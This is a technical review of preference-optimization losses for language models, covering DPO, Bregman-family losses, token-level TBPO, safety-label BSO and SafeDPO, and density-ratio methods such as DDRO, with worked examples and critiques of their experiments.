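Zhou and colleagues also apply their framework to SimPO. SimPO's minimum gap γ breaks the even-weight condition, but their choice model allows for the gap by letting annotators abstain. In the earlier case of γ = 1 and an 80% preference, SimPO's best margin is 2.15, which corresponds under the abstention model to 76% for the response, 4% against and 20% abstaining. If the annotators never actually abstain, the fitted model is wrong about them, even though the loss fits the framework.

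### Convexity

Most margin losses in use are convex in m. For SBA, the second derivative of the loss has the same sign as

(λ + 1) exp(−(λ + 1)m) − λ exp(λm).

This is never negative if λ lies between −1 and 0. For λ > 0, it becomes negative once the margin exceeds log((λ + 1)/λ) / (2λ + 1). At λ = 1, the LSIF case, this happens at m = 0.23, where the margin implies only a 56% probability that the chosen response is preferred. The Savage loss is also non-convex because it is concave for margins below −0.69, though Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses.

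The convex and Bregman families therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. DPO, exp(−m/2) and KLIEP belong to both. The hinge and squared losses belong only to the convex family, and LSIF and the Savage loss only to the Bregman family. Zhou and colleagues likewise find that a preference loss needs to be monotone but not convex. IPO's squared loss doesn't meet this requirement because it rises again beyond its minimum, but the loss they list as IPO stays flat there.

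Convexity in m affects how a policy distributes its margins, but it does not make training a convex problem, because the margin is a complicated function of a language model's parameters. Consider two pairs with margins of either 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 1.5. Under DPO, the average loss is 0.313 for the equal margins and 0.338 for the unequal ones. Under SBA with λ = 1, the averages are −0.66 and −0.74, so the unequal margins give the lower loss. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found a wider spread of margins at larger λ.

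Convexity also limits the force a Bregman loss can exert on a correctly ranked pair. The force of a convex loss never increases with the margin. Combined with the even-weight condition, this means that a convex Bregman loss scaled to match DPO's initial force of ½ at m = 0 exerts a force between R/2 and ½ on such a pair. At R = 0.01, the limits are 0.005 and 0.5, and DPO's force is 0.0099. A convex Bregman loss can therefore push confident pairs much harder than DPO does, but its force on them is always at least about half of DPO's.

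When the policy confidently disagrees with a label, the label may well be wrong, which is a reason to give that pair less weight. DPO gives such pairs the most weight, and the Savage loss reduces it. Tang and colleagues note that the Savage loss has been robust to outliers in classification. Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to misclassification noise. For every λ, SBA gives confident pairs more weight than DPO does, whether or not the label agrees with the policy.

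### What the Bregman family guarantees

The best reply to the deflationary view is that the Bregman family shows which changes to DPO leave its target unchanged. Kim and colleagues mention recent studies in which weighting each preference pair by confidence helped in practice, but such weighting can change the target without anyone noticing.

Multiplying DPO's gradient by σ(−m) concentrates training on pairs that the policy gets wrong, but it turns an 80% preference into a prediction of 67% because the weight is not an even function of m. Multiplying by σ(m) instead, to discount labels that look mistaken, makes the margin grow without limit for any preference above 50%. Multiplying by both keeps the target, because the product σ(m)σ(−m) is even, and gives half the Savage loss. Any other positive even function of m also keeps the target. The weight may also depend on the prompt or the two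 responses, provided that swapping the responses leaves it unchanged.

The Bregman derivation produces a usable loss from any generator and makes the condition hard to violate by accident. It isn't strictly necessary, because proper losses provide the same guarantee.

Another advantage is that switching between Bregman losses does not change the initial meaning of β, whereas switching from DPO to IPO does. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss for small margins by a linear term, which favors preferred responses, and a quadratic term, which keeps the policy close to the reference on the training pairs. The ratio |φ″(0) / φ′(0)| measures the relative strength of the quadratic term. It is ½ for every Bregman loss, because an even weight has zero slope at m = 0, but 1 for exp(−m) and for the squared loss, which IPO uses.

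The same calculation shows that, once the losses are on the same scale, the generator has little effect early in training. At m = 0.14, the margin in the earlier example where one probability doubled and the other halved, the force of SBA with λ = 1 is only 2.4% larger than DPO's. At m = 2, it is 15.5 times DPO's. Any benefit from the choice of generator therefore has to come from pairs that the policy already ranks correctly or incorrectly by a large margin.

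GPO's experiments suggest that, in practice, keeping DPO's target may not matter much for the quality of the trained model. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six losses in the table of minima, over a range of β, and scored checkpoints with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences. The two squared losses did best with β around 1 and most of the others with β closer to 10, as one would expect if the losses regularize with different strength. When PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries in a second comparison, the losses again performed about equally well, and choosing a good β mattered more than choosing the loss.

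These experiments cover a single task, and none of the six losses puts as much weight on confident pairs as KLIEP or LSIF does. Still, the hinge and squared losses performed about as well as the logistic loss, which counts against the idea that losses with DPO's target have a large advantage. The exponential loss, which is SBA at λ = −½ with a different β, looked slightly better than the rest in the first experiment, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

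## Ratio matching for single tokens and for safety labels

Even if proper losses give the same guarantee as Bregman divergences, the ratio view would still be useful if it led to objectives that are hard to find by trying functions of the reward margin. Two methods from May 2026 can help test this. Token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO) matches a ratio at every token, and Bregman safety optimization (BSO) puts safety labels into the ratio. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

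### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, but DPO's loss depends only on the margin m between whole responses. That margin is a sum of contributions from single tokens, and DPO's gradient gives each contribution the same weight, σ(−m). If a 200-token solution to an arithmetic problem is rejected because of a mistake at token 40, the loss pushes down the log-probabilities of the 39 correct tokens before it as strongly as that of the mistake.

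In principle this doesn't matter, because a distribution over whole responses fixes the probability of every next token after every prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far). DPO's target policy therefore already contains the right choice at each prefix, but only implicitly, and with one comparison per prompt we can rarely tell from the data which token made the difference.

Two earlier methods address this while keeping the Bradley–Terry model for whole responses. TDPO adds a KL penalty at each token, and TIS-DPO weights tokens by their estimated importance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, presented at ICML, instead apply the Bradley–Terry model to the tokens themselves. Write c_w and c_l for the prefixes of the preferred and the rejected response before position t. TBPO assumes

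P(y_t^w preferred to y_t^l) = σ(S(c_w, y_t^w) − S(c_l, y_t^l)).

In TBPO-Q, the score S is Q(c, y), the expected reward if token y follows prefix c and the reference policy generates the rest. In TBPO-A, S is the advantage, Q(c, y) minus V(c), where V(c) is the average of Q over the reference policy's choices of next token.

The target policy maximizes the expected advantage at each prefix, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. As in RLHF, there is an exact solution:

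π*(y | c) = π_ref(y | c) · exp(Q(c, y) / β) / Z(c).

In DPO the partition function cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. From the second token on, the prefixes usually differ, so a factor w_t = Z(c_l) / Z(c_w) remains in the model ratio:

R_t = [π(y_t^l | c_l) π_ref(y_t^w | c_w) / (π(y_t^w | c_w) π_ref(y_t^l | c_l)) · w_t]^β.

TBPO computes the BPO loss, h′(R_t)R_t − h(R_t) − h′(1/R_t), at each token position up to the length of the shorter response, then averages over those positions. Later tokens in the longer response do not affect the loss.

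Since w_t is unknown, TBPO-Q trains a small network on top of the language model to predict log Z. TBPO-A uses a different correction, exp(D(c_l) − D(c_w)), where D(c) is KL(π_ref ‖ π*) at prefix c, and estimates it by substituting the current policy for π*. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as two estimates of the same correction, but the formulas differ by a factor of exp((V(c_l) − V(c_w)) / β). If V is 0.5 higher for the winning prefix and β = 0.1, they differ by a factor of about 150.

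### One label for every token

Preference datasets label whole responses rather than individual tokens. To get token preferences from these labels, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one prefix to another is the product of the preferences at each token so far. They then state one theorem that the Bregman divergence between the token ratios is lowest at π*, given a flexible enough model and data that cover every comparison, and a second that the loss above equals this divergence plus a constant. Both theorems also require the token-level Bradley–Terry model and the exact w_t.

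The product rule gives preference probabilities that don't generally sum to one. If annotators are indifferent at each of two tokens, it gives each response a 25% chance of winning, for a total of only 50%. The product is the chance that a response wins at every token, but a label only records which response won overall.

The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. TBPO's proof uses BPO's swap of winner and loser at position t but leaves the preference over the earlier tokens in its original order. R_t becomes 1/R_t only if the prefixes are swapped too. Suppose the first response is preferred 60% of the time at each of two tokens. Under the product rule, it wins both with probability 0.36, and the other response wins both with probability 0.16. The loss at the second token is therefore lowest at odds of 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25, a preference of 69%. By the tenth token, the same calculation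 gives a preference of 98%.

A learned correction w_t can absorb this error, because the excess comes from earlier tokens and is therefore the same for every possible next token after a given prefix. The network in TBPO-Q could do this if it is trained on the preference loss. TBPO-A calculates its correction from a formula, so it cannot adjust for the error.

TBPO-Q has a simpler justification that doesn't need the product rule. If we define the token preference as the probability that a response starting with one prefix and token beats a response starting with the other, the label is a direct sample of that preference. If the reference policy generates the rest of both responses, and the reward depends on the finished text, the log-odds are roughly the difference in Q. They are not exactly equal because averaging preference probabilities over possible endings is different from averaging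 rewards. The assumption about the reference policy also fails for much of the UltraFeedback text, which comes from other models.

Even with perfect token preferences, TBPO's target is not the RLHF optimum, because Q is calculated as if the reference policy takes over after the next token. Suppose a response has two tokens and the reference policy starts with A or B equally often. After A the reward is always 0.6. After B it is 1 or 0, depending on a second token that the reference policy picks at random. Then Q is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so with β = 0.1 TBPO's target policy starts with A 73% of the time. The RLHF optimum starts with B 96% of the time, because it also favours the second token that gives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.71 for TBPO's target and 0.99 for the RLHF optimum. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that token-level training could favour choices that look good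 locally but are worse overall. They expect w_t and the growing prefixes to limit this, but in this example the problem is in the target itself.

### Do the gains exceed the errors?

The experiments used two models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mistral 7B was trained on UltraFeedback pairs, and Llama 3 8B on a version of UltraFeedback with preferences from the reward model ArmoRM. The main measure was the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

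| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| BPO, with SBA | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |
| TBPO with w_t = 1 | – | 68.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues give a standard error for each benchmark but not for the averages. If the benchmark errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.46 for an average and 0.65 for the difference between two methods' averages. On Llama, TBPO-A beats DPO by 4.3 points and the best other method, TDPO, by 2.6 points, about four standard errors. On Mistral, TBPO-Q beats DPO by 1.6 points and TIS-DPO by 1.3 points, only about two standard errors.

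The individual scores are less uniform. On Mistral, TBPO-Q scored 39.3 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and DPO scored 34.9, each with an error of about 1.3. TDPO was ahead on the science questions of ARC, and TIS-DPO was ahead on TruthfulQA. On Llama, the lead on TruthfulQA was smaller than the error of the difference. These errors reflect the limited number of test questions and don't include variation between training runs.

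Language model judges also preferred TBPO. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, TBPO-Q won 73% to 77% of comparisons against DPO, 70% to 72% against TIS-DPO and 66% to 68% against TDPO, depending on the judge. With 160 comparisons per pairing, the sampling error is below 4 points. On 200 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue, the two TBPO variants beat the dataset's preferred response 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for the other methods. TBPO's answers were also shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain these results.

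Fixing w_t at 1 lowered the Llama average by about two points, leaving it 0.5 points above TDPO, which is within the error, and 2.1 above DPO. The correction therefore seems to matter for the advantage over other token-level methods. The reason is less clear, because TBPO-Q and TBPO-A scored almost the same with corrections that should be very different.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs lowered both variants' scores by about three points, leaving them slightly below TDPO trained on clean labels. Nguyen and colleagues did not train the other methods on noisy labels, so it is unclear whether TBPO is more sensitive to noise. TBPO took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to train as DPO, while TIS-DPO took three times as long.

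### The generator in TBPO

TBPO used SBA with λ = 0 and s = 4, which is KLIEP's loss on a different scale. It reports no experiments with other generators, but the choice probably made little difference unless the learned correction moved the ratios far from 1. The token margin m_t = −log R_t is usually small because it covers a single pair of tokens. At a margin of 0.14, as in the earlier example of doubling one probability and halving the other, the force of this loss is 0.5% larger than that of the logistic loss. If one probability rises tenfold and the other falls to a tenth, the difference is about 5%.

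The only comparison of generators in these experiments is between BPO and DPO on whole responses. BPO scored lower on both models, but the differences are within two standard errors, and its scores come from a reimplementation because Kim and colleagues had not released their code.

At a margin of 3, DPO's force on a pair falls to 0.05. If the same total is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token margin is 0.015 and TBPO's force on it is still 0.50. Leaving w_t aside, TBPO therefore raises the average token margin with a nearly constant force. Some of its advantage could come from this constant force, from averaging over length, or from ignoring the end of the longer response. The experiments lack a useful control, which is a linear loss on the average margin over the same tokens.

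TBPO's objective lies outside GPO because it depends on more than the whole-response margin. Still, anyone could apply an ordinary margin loss to each token, though they might miss w_t. This term comes from the partition functions in the KL-regularized objective and would be needed with the logistic loss as well.

### Adding safety labels to the ratio

The more helpful of two responses may also be the more dangerous, for example when someone asks how to make a weapon, so training on helpfulness preferences alone can reward harmful answers. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains separate reward and cost models and balances them during reinforcement learning. BSO avoids these extra models by using a dataset with a helpfulness preference for each pair of responses and a safety label s for each response (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe).

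In *BSO*, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. The target policy becomes

π_safe(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − C s(x, y)) / β) / Z(x).

With a Bradley–Terry model for helpfulness, the same steps as in BPO give the model ratio

R = exp(−[m + C(s_w − s_l)]).

The data ratio is still the odds that the helpfulness comparison goes the other way. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both m and s_w − s_l, so R becomes 1/R. BPO's derivation then works without changes, and every generator leads to π_safe. The ratio view shows how to add an offset to the margin without losing this guarantee. The offset has to change sign when the responses are swapped, which SimPO's fixed gap γ does not do.

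Suppose annotators find an unsafe response more helpful than a safe one 80% of the time, both are equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the target policy makes the unsafe response about a million times as likely as the safe one. With a penalty of C = 5, it makes the unsafe response about 2 · 10^−16 times as likely. However, the penalty is the same for every unsafe response, whether it is a rude remark or instructions for an attack.

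If C = 0 or both responses have the same safety label, BSO reduces to BPO. With the logistic generator, the BSO loss is −log σ(m + C(s_w − s_l)). *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a loss of the same form, with a safety margin Δ in place of C.

### The algorithm has a different target

Nguyen and colleagues found that a large C makes training unstable, so they change the data before training. If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, they swap the two. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. SafeDPO uses the same two rules. Nguyen and colleagues then train with what they call a moderate C.

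After the swap, the safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. No finite margin can match such a preference, so the training target gives unsafe responses zero probability, whatever the value of C. The finite penalty in π_safe no longer describes this target, and C only affects how training approaches it. *SafeDPO* proves this for the logistic loss, where adding Δ does not change the set of optimal policies.

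This weakens *BSO*'s claim that its derivation gives a principled reason for a margin that SafeDPO added as a heuristic. The derivation holds for the original helpfulness labels, but both methods train on changed labels. SafeDPO's swapping rule has its own derivation, from the constraint that unsafe responses have zero probability. Under either derivation, dropping pairs means the model gets no training signal from prompts that have only unsafe responses in the data.

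In the margin-loss literature, *SafeDPO* had also already proposed a family of this kind, called SafeDAA, which applies the same data changes and margin to any convex loss. Its claim that the guarantees carry over is wrong for IPO's squared loss, which is lowest at a margin of 1 + Δ between a safe and an unsafe response. Unsafe responses therefore keep some probability, and Δ only changes how much. Bregman losses avoid this problem because they keep falling as the margin grows, but DPO's logistic loss does too.

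### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the generator in BSO

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. They compared BSO with SFT, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. Each model generated one response per test prompt. A public reward model scored the response for helpfulness, and a cost model from the same developers classified it as harmless or harmful.

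BSO had the best combination of the two scores on both models, with a smaller lead on Llama. DeepSeek-V4, as judge, also rated BSO's Llama responses the most helpful and the most often safe. The results appear as plots without a table of scores or error analysis, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are. The researchers also tried eight values of C and six of λ on Qwen, apparently using the test metrics they report, which favours the method they tuned. At the best setting, C = 30 and λ = 0.2, they describe BSO as only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO.

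The generator should matter much more here than in TBPO. At the start of training, m is 0, so with C = 30, a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser has R = exp(30), or about 10^13. The table shows the resulting force on the margin, calculated from the published formulas.

| Generator | Safe winner, unsafe loser | Both responses safe |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.5 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 3 · 10^12 | 0.5 |
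| SBA, λ = 0.2 | 10^15 | 0.5 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 3 · 10^25 | 0.5 |

The paper recommends SBA because it emphasizes pairs with a safe winner while keeping the force on other pairs at 0.5. But a training step adds the gradients of a whole batch and then scales the sum down if it is too large, and a force of 0.5 is negligible next to one of 10^15. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the model initially learns almost nothing about helpfulness among safe responses from any batch that contains one of these mixed pairs.

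Among the values of λ tested, 0.2 did best, performance declined gradually up to 0.5, and both scores collapsed at 0.6 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to too much weight on the safety pairs. So λ matters mostly when it is too large. None of these settings is the logistic loss. The closest test of the logistic choice is the comparison with SafeDPO, but it isolates the generator only if both methods use the same safety margin and are tuned equally carefully. Running BSO's code with the logistic generator over the same eight values of C would settle the question, and one run on Qwen takes about 20 minutes.

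The two metrics also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is an important failure. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on base models from eight families, using safety preference data from the same PKU project. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests best, but they also refused more benign prompts and gave lower-quality answers. IPO models refused fewer benign prompts, but their safety improved only a little. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran the study to support their own new method and did not test BSO. BSO pushes even harder than SafeDPO on pairs with an unsafe response, so models trained with it may well refuse too much, a risk Nguyen and colleagues also mention.

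## Two target policies

BPO, TBPO and BSO derive their target policies from the odds of comparisons, while DDRO aims at p_good, the distribution of preferred responses. Even with the same annotators and reference policy, these targets can differ by several orders of magnitude. More data cannot remove this difference, because it only brings each method closer to its own target.

### Two responses

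Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and annotators always see both and prefer A 80% of the time. The distribution of preferred responses is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

DPO's target multiplies the reference odds by 4^(1/β), because annotators prefer A with odds of 4 to 1. At β = 1 this gives (0.8, 0.2) again. At β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, or about (0.94, 0.06), and at β = 0.1 they are about a million to one. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.1 for dialogue and β = 0.5 for summarization.

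The match at β = 1 depends on the equal reference probabilities. The table shows the target probability of A in this case and when the reference policy gives A a probability of only 10%.

| Target | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| p_good, if annotators always compare A with B | 80% | 80% |
| p_good, if they compare two independent reference samples | 65% | 15% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 80% | 31% |
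| DPO, β = 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

DPO's target policy depends on β but not on which pairs the annotators saw, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons link all the responses. The other target, p_good, has no β, but it changes with how the researchers chose the pairs.

### The better of two samples

The second row of the table is the natural case for theory, since developers often collect comparisons by sampling two responses from the same model. Let w(y | x) be the probability that annotators prefer y to a fresh sample from the reference policy, with a coin toss if the two are identical. A comparison produces y as the preferred response if the first sample is y and wins, or if the second sample is y and wins. Each of these has probability π_ref(y | x) · w(y | x), so

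p_good(y | x) = 2 π_ref(y | x) · w(y | x).

Similarly, p_bad(y | x) = 2 π_ref(y | x) · (1 − w(y | x)).

Since w is at most 1, p_good can at most double a response's probability under π_ref. The average of p_good and p_bad is exactly π_ref, so DDRO's mixture assumption holds with t = 1/2 for every prompt. Neither result needs the Bradley–Terry model. If that model holds, w increases with the reward, so p_good and DPO's target rank responses in the same order relative to the reference policy, but they differ in how far they move from it.

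The limit on p_good also limits how good the resulting policy can be. Suppose annotators always agree on a strict ranking and no response ever repeats. A sample from p_good is then the better of two reference samples, and it beats a third whenever the best of the three is among the first two, which happens two-thirds of the time. Disagreement, ties and cycles can only lower this figure, so even a perfect fit to p_good beats the reference policy in at most 67% of comparisons. A developer can exceed this limit by collecting new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and repeating the process. With fully consistent annotators, three rounds give the best of eight reference samples, which beats a sample from the original policy 89% of the time.

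### What the minority's choices mean

Which target is better depends partly on why 20% of the choices went to B. If those choices were mistakes, a policy that matches p_good reproduces them. If they reflect a different taste, DPO's target at β = 0.1 leaves it almost unrepresented. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a bias caused by the KL penalty, calls the extreme case "preference collapse", and proposes a regularizer that makes the policy match the preferences.

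Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, instead judge methods by a form of win rate, which they prove is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how common each response is. In the example with independent samples and equal reference probabilities, p_good beats the reference policy 55% of the time. DPO's target beats it 59% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1, the highest rate any policy can achieve. Small values of β look best by this measure, but it gives no credit for keeping B.

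Zhang and Ranganath also prove that DPO and supervised fine-tuning on preferred samples lack two theoretical advantages of methods that optimize win rate directly. This matters for DDRO too, because DDRO and supervised fine-tuning on preferred samples both target p_good.

### Cyclic preferences

Higuchi and Suzuki argue for p_good because the Bradley–Terry model can't represent preference cycles, however much data there is. In their proof, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability q. Since σ is strictly increasing, the three reward differences must be equal. They also sum to zero, so each is zero and q must be 1/2.

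Preference cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The proof is correct, but it is a weak argument for DDRO because DDRO, like DPO, returns the reference policy for such a cycle. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for its own method, RDRO, which replaces DDRO's ratio with a bounded one. It points out that SPIN, a self-play method that trains on single good responses, ends up with DPO's objective and so can't represent cycles. RDRO can't either, since its target is also p_good.

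An uneven cycle is more informative because the methods disagree on it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The table shows the target policies, calculated from exact expectations, when the reference probabilities are equal, the pairs are equally frequent and β = 1.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_good | 40.0% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
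| DPO | 48.1% | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| BPO with KLIEP | 47.8% | 27.0% | 25.2% |
| BPO with LSIF | 54.5% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| Nash equilibrium | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

The last row describes the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Some methods treat preference learning as a two-player game and aim for this policy, which is the game's equilibrium. It can accommodate cyclic preferences.

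When the Bradley–Terry model holds, every generator leads to the same policy. It does not hold here, so the generator can affect the ranking. DPO puts B above C, while LSIF reverses them. LSIF gives the most weight to confident predictions, so B's heavy losses to A count for more than its wins over C. These differences are hard to see when β is small, because at β = 0.1 all three BPO losses give A more than 99% of the probability. The equilibrium still gives C the highest probability, so the choice of target matters more here than the choice of generator.

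### Consistent for which target?

BPO is statistically consistent for every generator if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the model class contains the target policy, the margins stay bounded, the class isn't too complex for the amount of data, and the data cover enough pairs with repeated or independent labels. Under these conditions, the average loss approaches its expected value and the fitted policy approaches the target. Takahashi and colleagues say that BPO offers no guarantee of consistency, and Kim and colleagues prove no convergence theorem for finite datasets, but one follows by standard steps from Kim and colleagues' result on the target policy.

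The disagreement comes largely from different definitions of the goal. Takahashi and colleagues follow Higuchi and Suzuki in using "true human preference" to mean the distribution of preferred responses, and they add that the preferences are those of a particular annotator, not of all humans. BPO is generally inconsistent under this definition because it converges to a different distribution. DDRO is likewise inconsistent if the goal is DPO's target.

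When the Bradley–Terry model fails, BPO still converges to a policy under similar conditions, but which policy depends on the generator and on how often each pair appears in the data. DDRO's result does not depend on the generator when its own assumptions hold, but it is still affected by how the data were collected, because p_good depends on which responses the annotators compared.

### What unpaired labels leave out

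Kim and colleagues make two objections to DDRO. The first is that unpaired data can't capture preferences between specific responses, which can cause errors. Suppose annotators like A and B equally and prefer either of them to C 90% of the time. Half the comparisons are between A and B, and half are between B and C.

| Response | Share of all responses | Share of preferred | Share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
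| A | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| C | 25% | 5% | 45% |

If the reference policy matches the first column, DDRO's target leaves A at 25% and raises B from 50% to 70%. B looks better only because it was paired with a weaker response. DPO's target takes the pairings into account, so it treats A and B as equally good and raises both by the same factor. The problem disappears when annotators compare independent samples from the reference policy, because every response is then paired with the same mix of alternatives.

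Their second objection is that rejected responses appear in DDRO's loss but don't affect the definition of its target. This is true, but less damaging than it sounds, because under the mixture assumption the reference policy, t and p_good determine p_bad. Rejected responses therefore provide a second source of information about p_good. If the assumption is false, the two sources conflict, and the fitted policy is a compromise between them.

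### When other models wrote the responses

The mixture assumption fails for UltraFeedback because other models wrote the responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A a probability of 10%. If annotators always compare A with B, A makes up 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones. Any mixture of the two gives A between 20% and 80%, so none can equal the reference policy. Minimizing DDRO's logistic loss with t = 1/2 then gives A a probability of only 16% instead of the intended 80%.

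Long responses make such mismatches more severe. If another model makes each token of a 300-token response 5% more likely than the reference policy does, it makes the whole response about two million times as likely. At t = 1/2, the mixture assumption allows a factor of at most two.

The way researchers select pairs can also break the assumption with t = 1/2, even if the reference policy wrote everything. Higuchi and Suzuki's UltraFeedback pairs set the best of four responses against a random one of the other three. Treat the four as independent samples from the reference policy, without ties, and let F be the share of possible responses that are worse than y. Then

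p_good / π_ref = 4F³ and p_bad / π_ref = (4/3)(1 − F³).

These combine to give the reference policy at t = 1/4. However, splitting the pairs gives equal numbers of good and bad responses, which would suggest t = 1/2. At t = 1/2, the assumed limit of twice the reference probability is too low for the best 21% of responses, which make up 60% of the preferred ones.

One could test the assumption by mixing a dataset's good and bad responses in proportions t and 1 − t, then training a classifier to distinguish this mixture from fresh samples of the reference policy. If the assumption holds, no classifier can do better than chance. Neither Higuchi and Suzuki nor Takahashi and colleagues report such a test.

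### When the share of good responses varies

DDRO also assumes the same t for every prompt. Suppose 10% of responses to a hard prompt are good, and 90% of responses to an easy one are. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each for both prompts. Annotators label A good 18% of the time and B 2% of the time on the hard prompt, and A 98% and B 82% of the time on the easy one.

| Probability of A | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
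|---|---|---|
| p_good | 90% | 54% |
| DDRO with t = 1/2 | 72% | 72% |
| RDRO with t = 1/2 | 81% | 69% |

DDRO learns the same policy for both prompts. At t = 1/2 and with equal reference probabilities, it averages two estimates of A's probability, one from the good responses and one from the bad. These are 90% and 54% on the hard prompt and 54% and 90% on the easy one, so the average is the same. RDRO does somewhat better with the same wrong value of t, but also misses both targets.

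Takahashi and colleagues set t to the share of good responses in each dataset. UF-G has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with only one kind of response per prompt, so t = 0.39. MIX-14K splits existing pairs, giving every prompt one good and one bad response, so t = 0.5. This even split comes from the pairing and doesn't show that the reference policy answers well half the time. However, 0.5 would still be the correct value if each pair consisted of two independent samples from the reference policy, because "good" would then mean only "better than the other response".

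The RDRO paper acknowledges that the true share may vary between prompts in both datasets. In RDRO's defence, it notes that the method performs well anyway, that changing t has little effect on its scores, and that its error bound stays finite for any fixed t between 0 and 1. The last point doesn't help much, because the proof of the bound uses the mixture assumption. The paper suggests estimating a separate t for each prompt with a small model. This would be difficult on UF-G, because a prompt with only good or only bad responses provides little information about its own share, so the small model would have to infer it from similar prompts.

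## Why estimated ratios diverge, and the remedies

More data brings a method closer to its target only if training is stable. Training with losses that estimate ratios is often unstable because the estimated ratio can grow by many orders of magnitude. One cause is that the distributions of preferred and rejected responses may overlap so little that the true ratio is enormous. Another is that annotators usually label each pair only once, so nothing in the sample limits the estimate.

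### When good and bad responses barely overlap

If an outcome is possible under one distribution and impossible under another, the ratio of its probabilities is infinite or zero. A language model gives every text some probability, so exact zeros don't occur, but near-zeros do. In the refusal dataset of Haldar and colleagues, the bad response to every safe prompt is the same sentence, which hardly ever appears among the good responses to those prompts.

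Takahashi and colleagues attribute the instability of DDRO, which estimates p_bad / p_good, to such gaps. This ratio diverges where good responses are rare. With the logistic generator, however, large values of the ratio are harmless. They occur when u = π / π_ref is close to 0, where DDRO's weight on lowering a bad response, u / (2 − u) at t = 0.5, also approaches 0. The weight diverges as u approaches 2, where bad responses are rare.

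Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A makes up 99% of the good responses and 1% of the bad ones. DDRO's target gives A a probability of 0.99, so u is 1.98, just below 2, where the loss becomes undefined. A bad response A then has a weight of 99. The upward and downward pushes on A cancel on average, because A appears 99 times as often among the good responses. But the downward push comes from rare examples with very large weights, which cause gradient spikes during training. If A makes up 99.9% of the good responses, the weight rises to 999.

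BPO with a large λ has the same problem. Suppose 99% of annotators agree on a pair. Under SBA with λ = 1, the loss gradient with respect to the margin at the target policy has a magnitude of about 25 for the majority label and about 2,450 for the minority label. Under DPO, the magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.99.

### When each pair has one label

On a pair with a single label, no BPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, but how far the loss can fall depends on the generator. In terms of the reward margin m, the losses are

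- DPO: log(1 + exp(−m))
- KLIEP: exp(−m) − m
- LSIF: exp(−2m) − 2 exp(m)

At m = 10 the three losses are about 0.00005, −10 and −44,000. DPO's loss flattens out just above zero, while the other two fall without bound. Within the SBA family, the loss has a lower bound when λ is between −1 and 0, but not when λ is 0 or more. Kim and colleagues trained their Llama benchmark model with λ = −0.5, so its loss has a lower bound.

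In practice, the losses differ in how fast the margin grows. If the margin of one pair were a free parameter that moved at a speed equal to the force on it, it would start at a speed of 0.5 under all four losses in the table, with s = 4 for the SBA losses.

| Loss | Margin at time 3 | Margin at time 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.07 | 4.6 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.12 | 6.5 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 1.17 | 25.7 |
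| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 2.46 | infinite |

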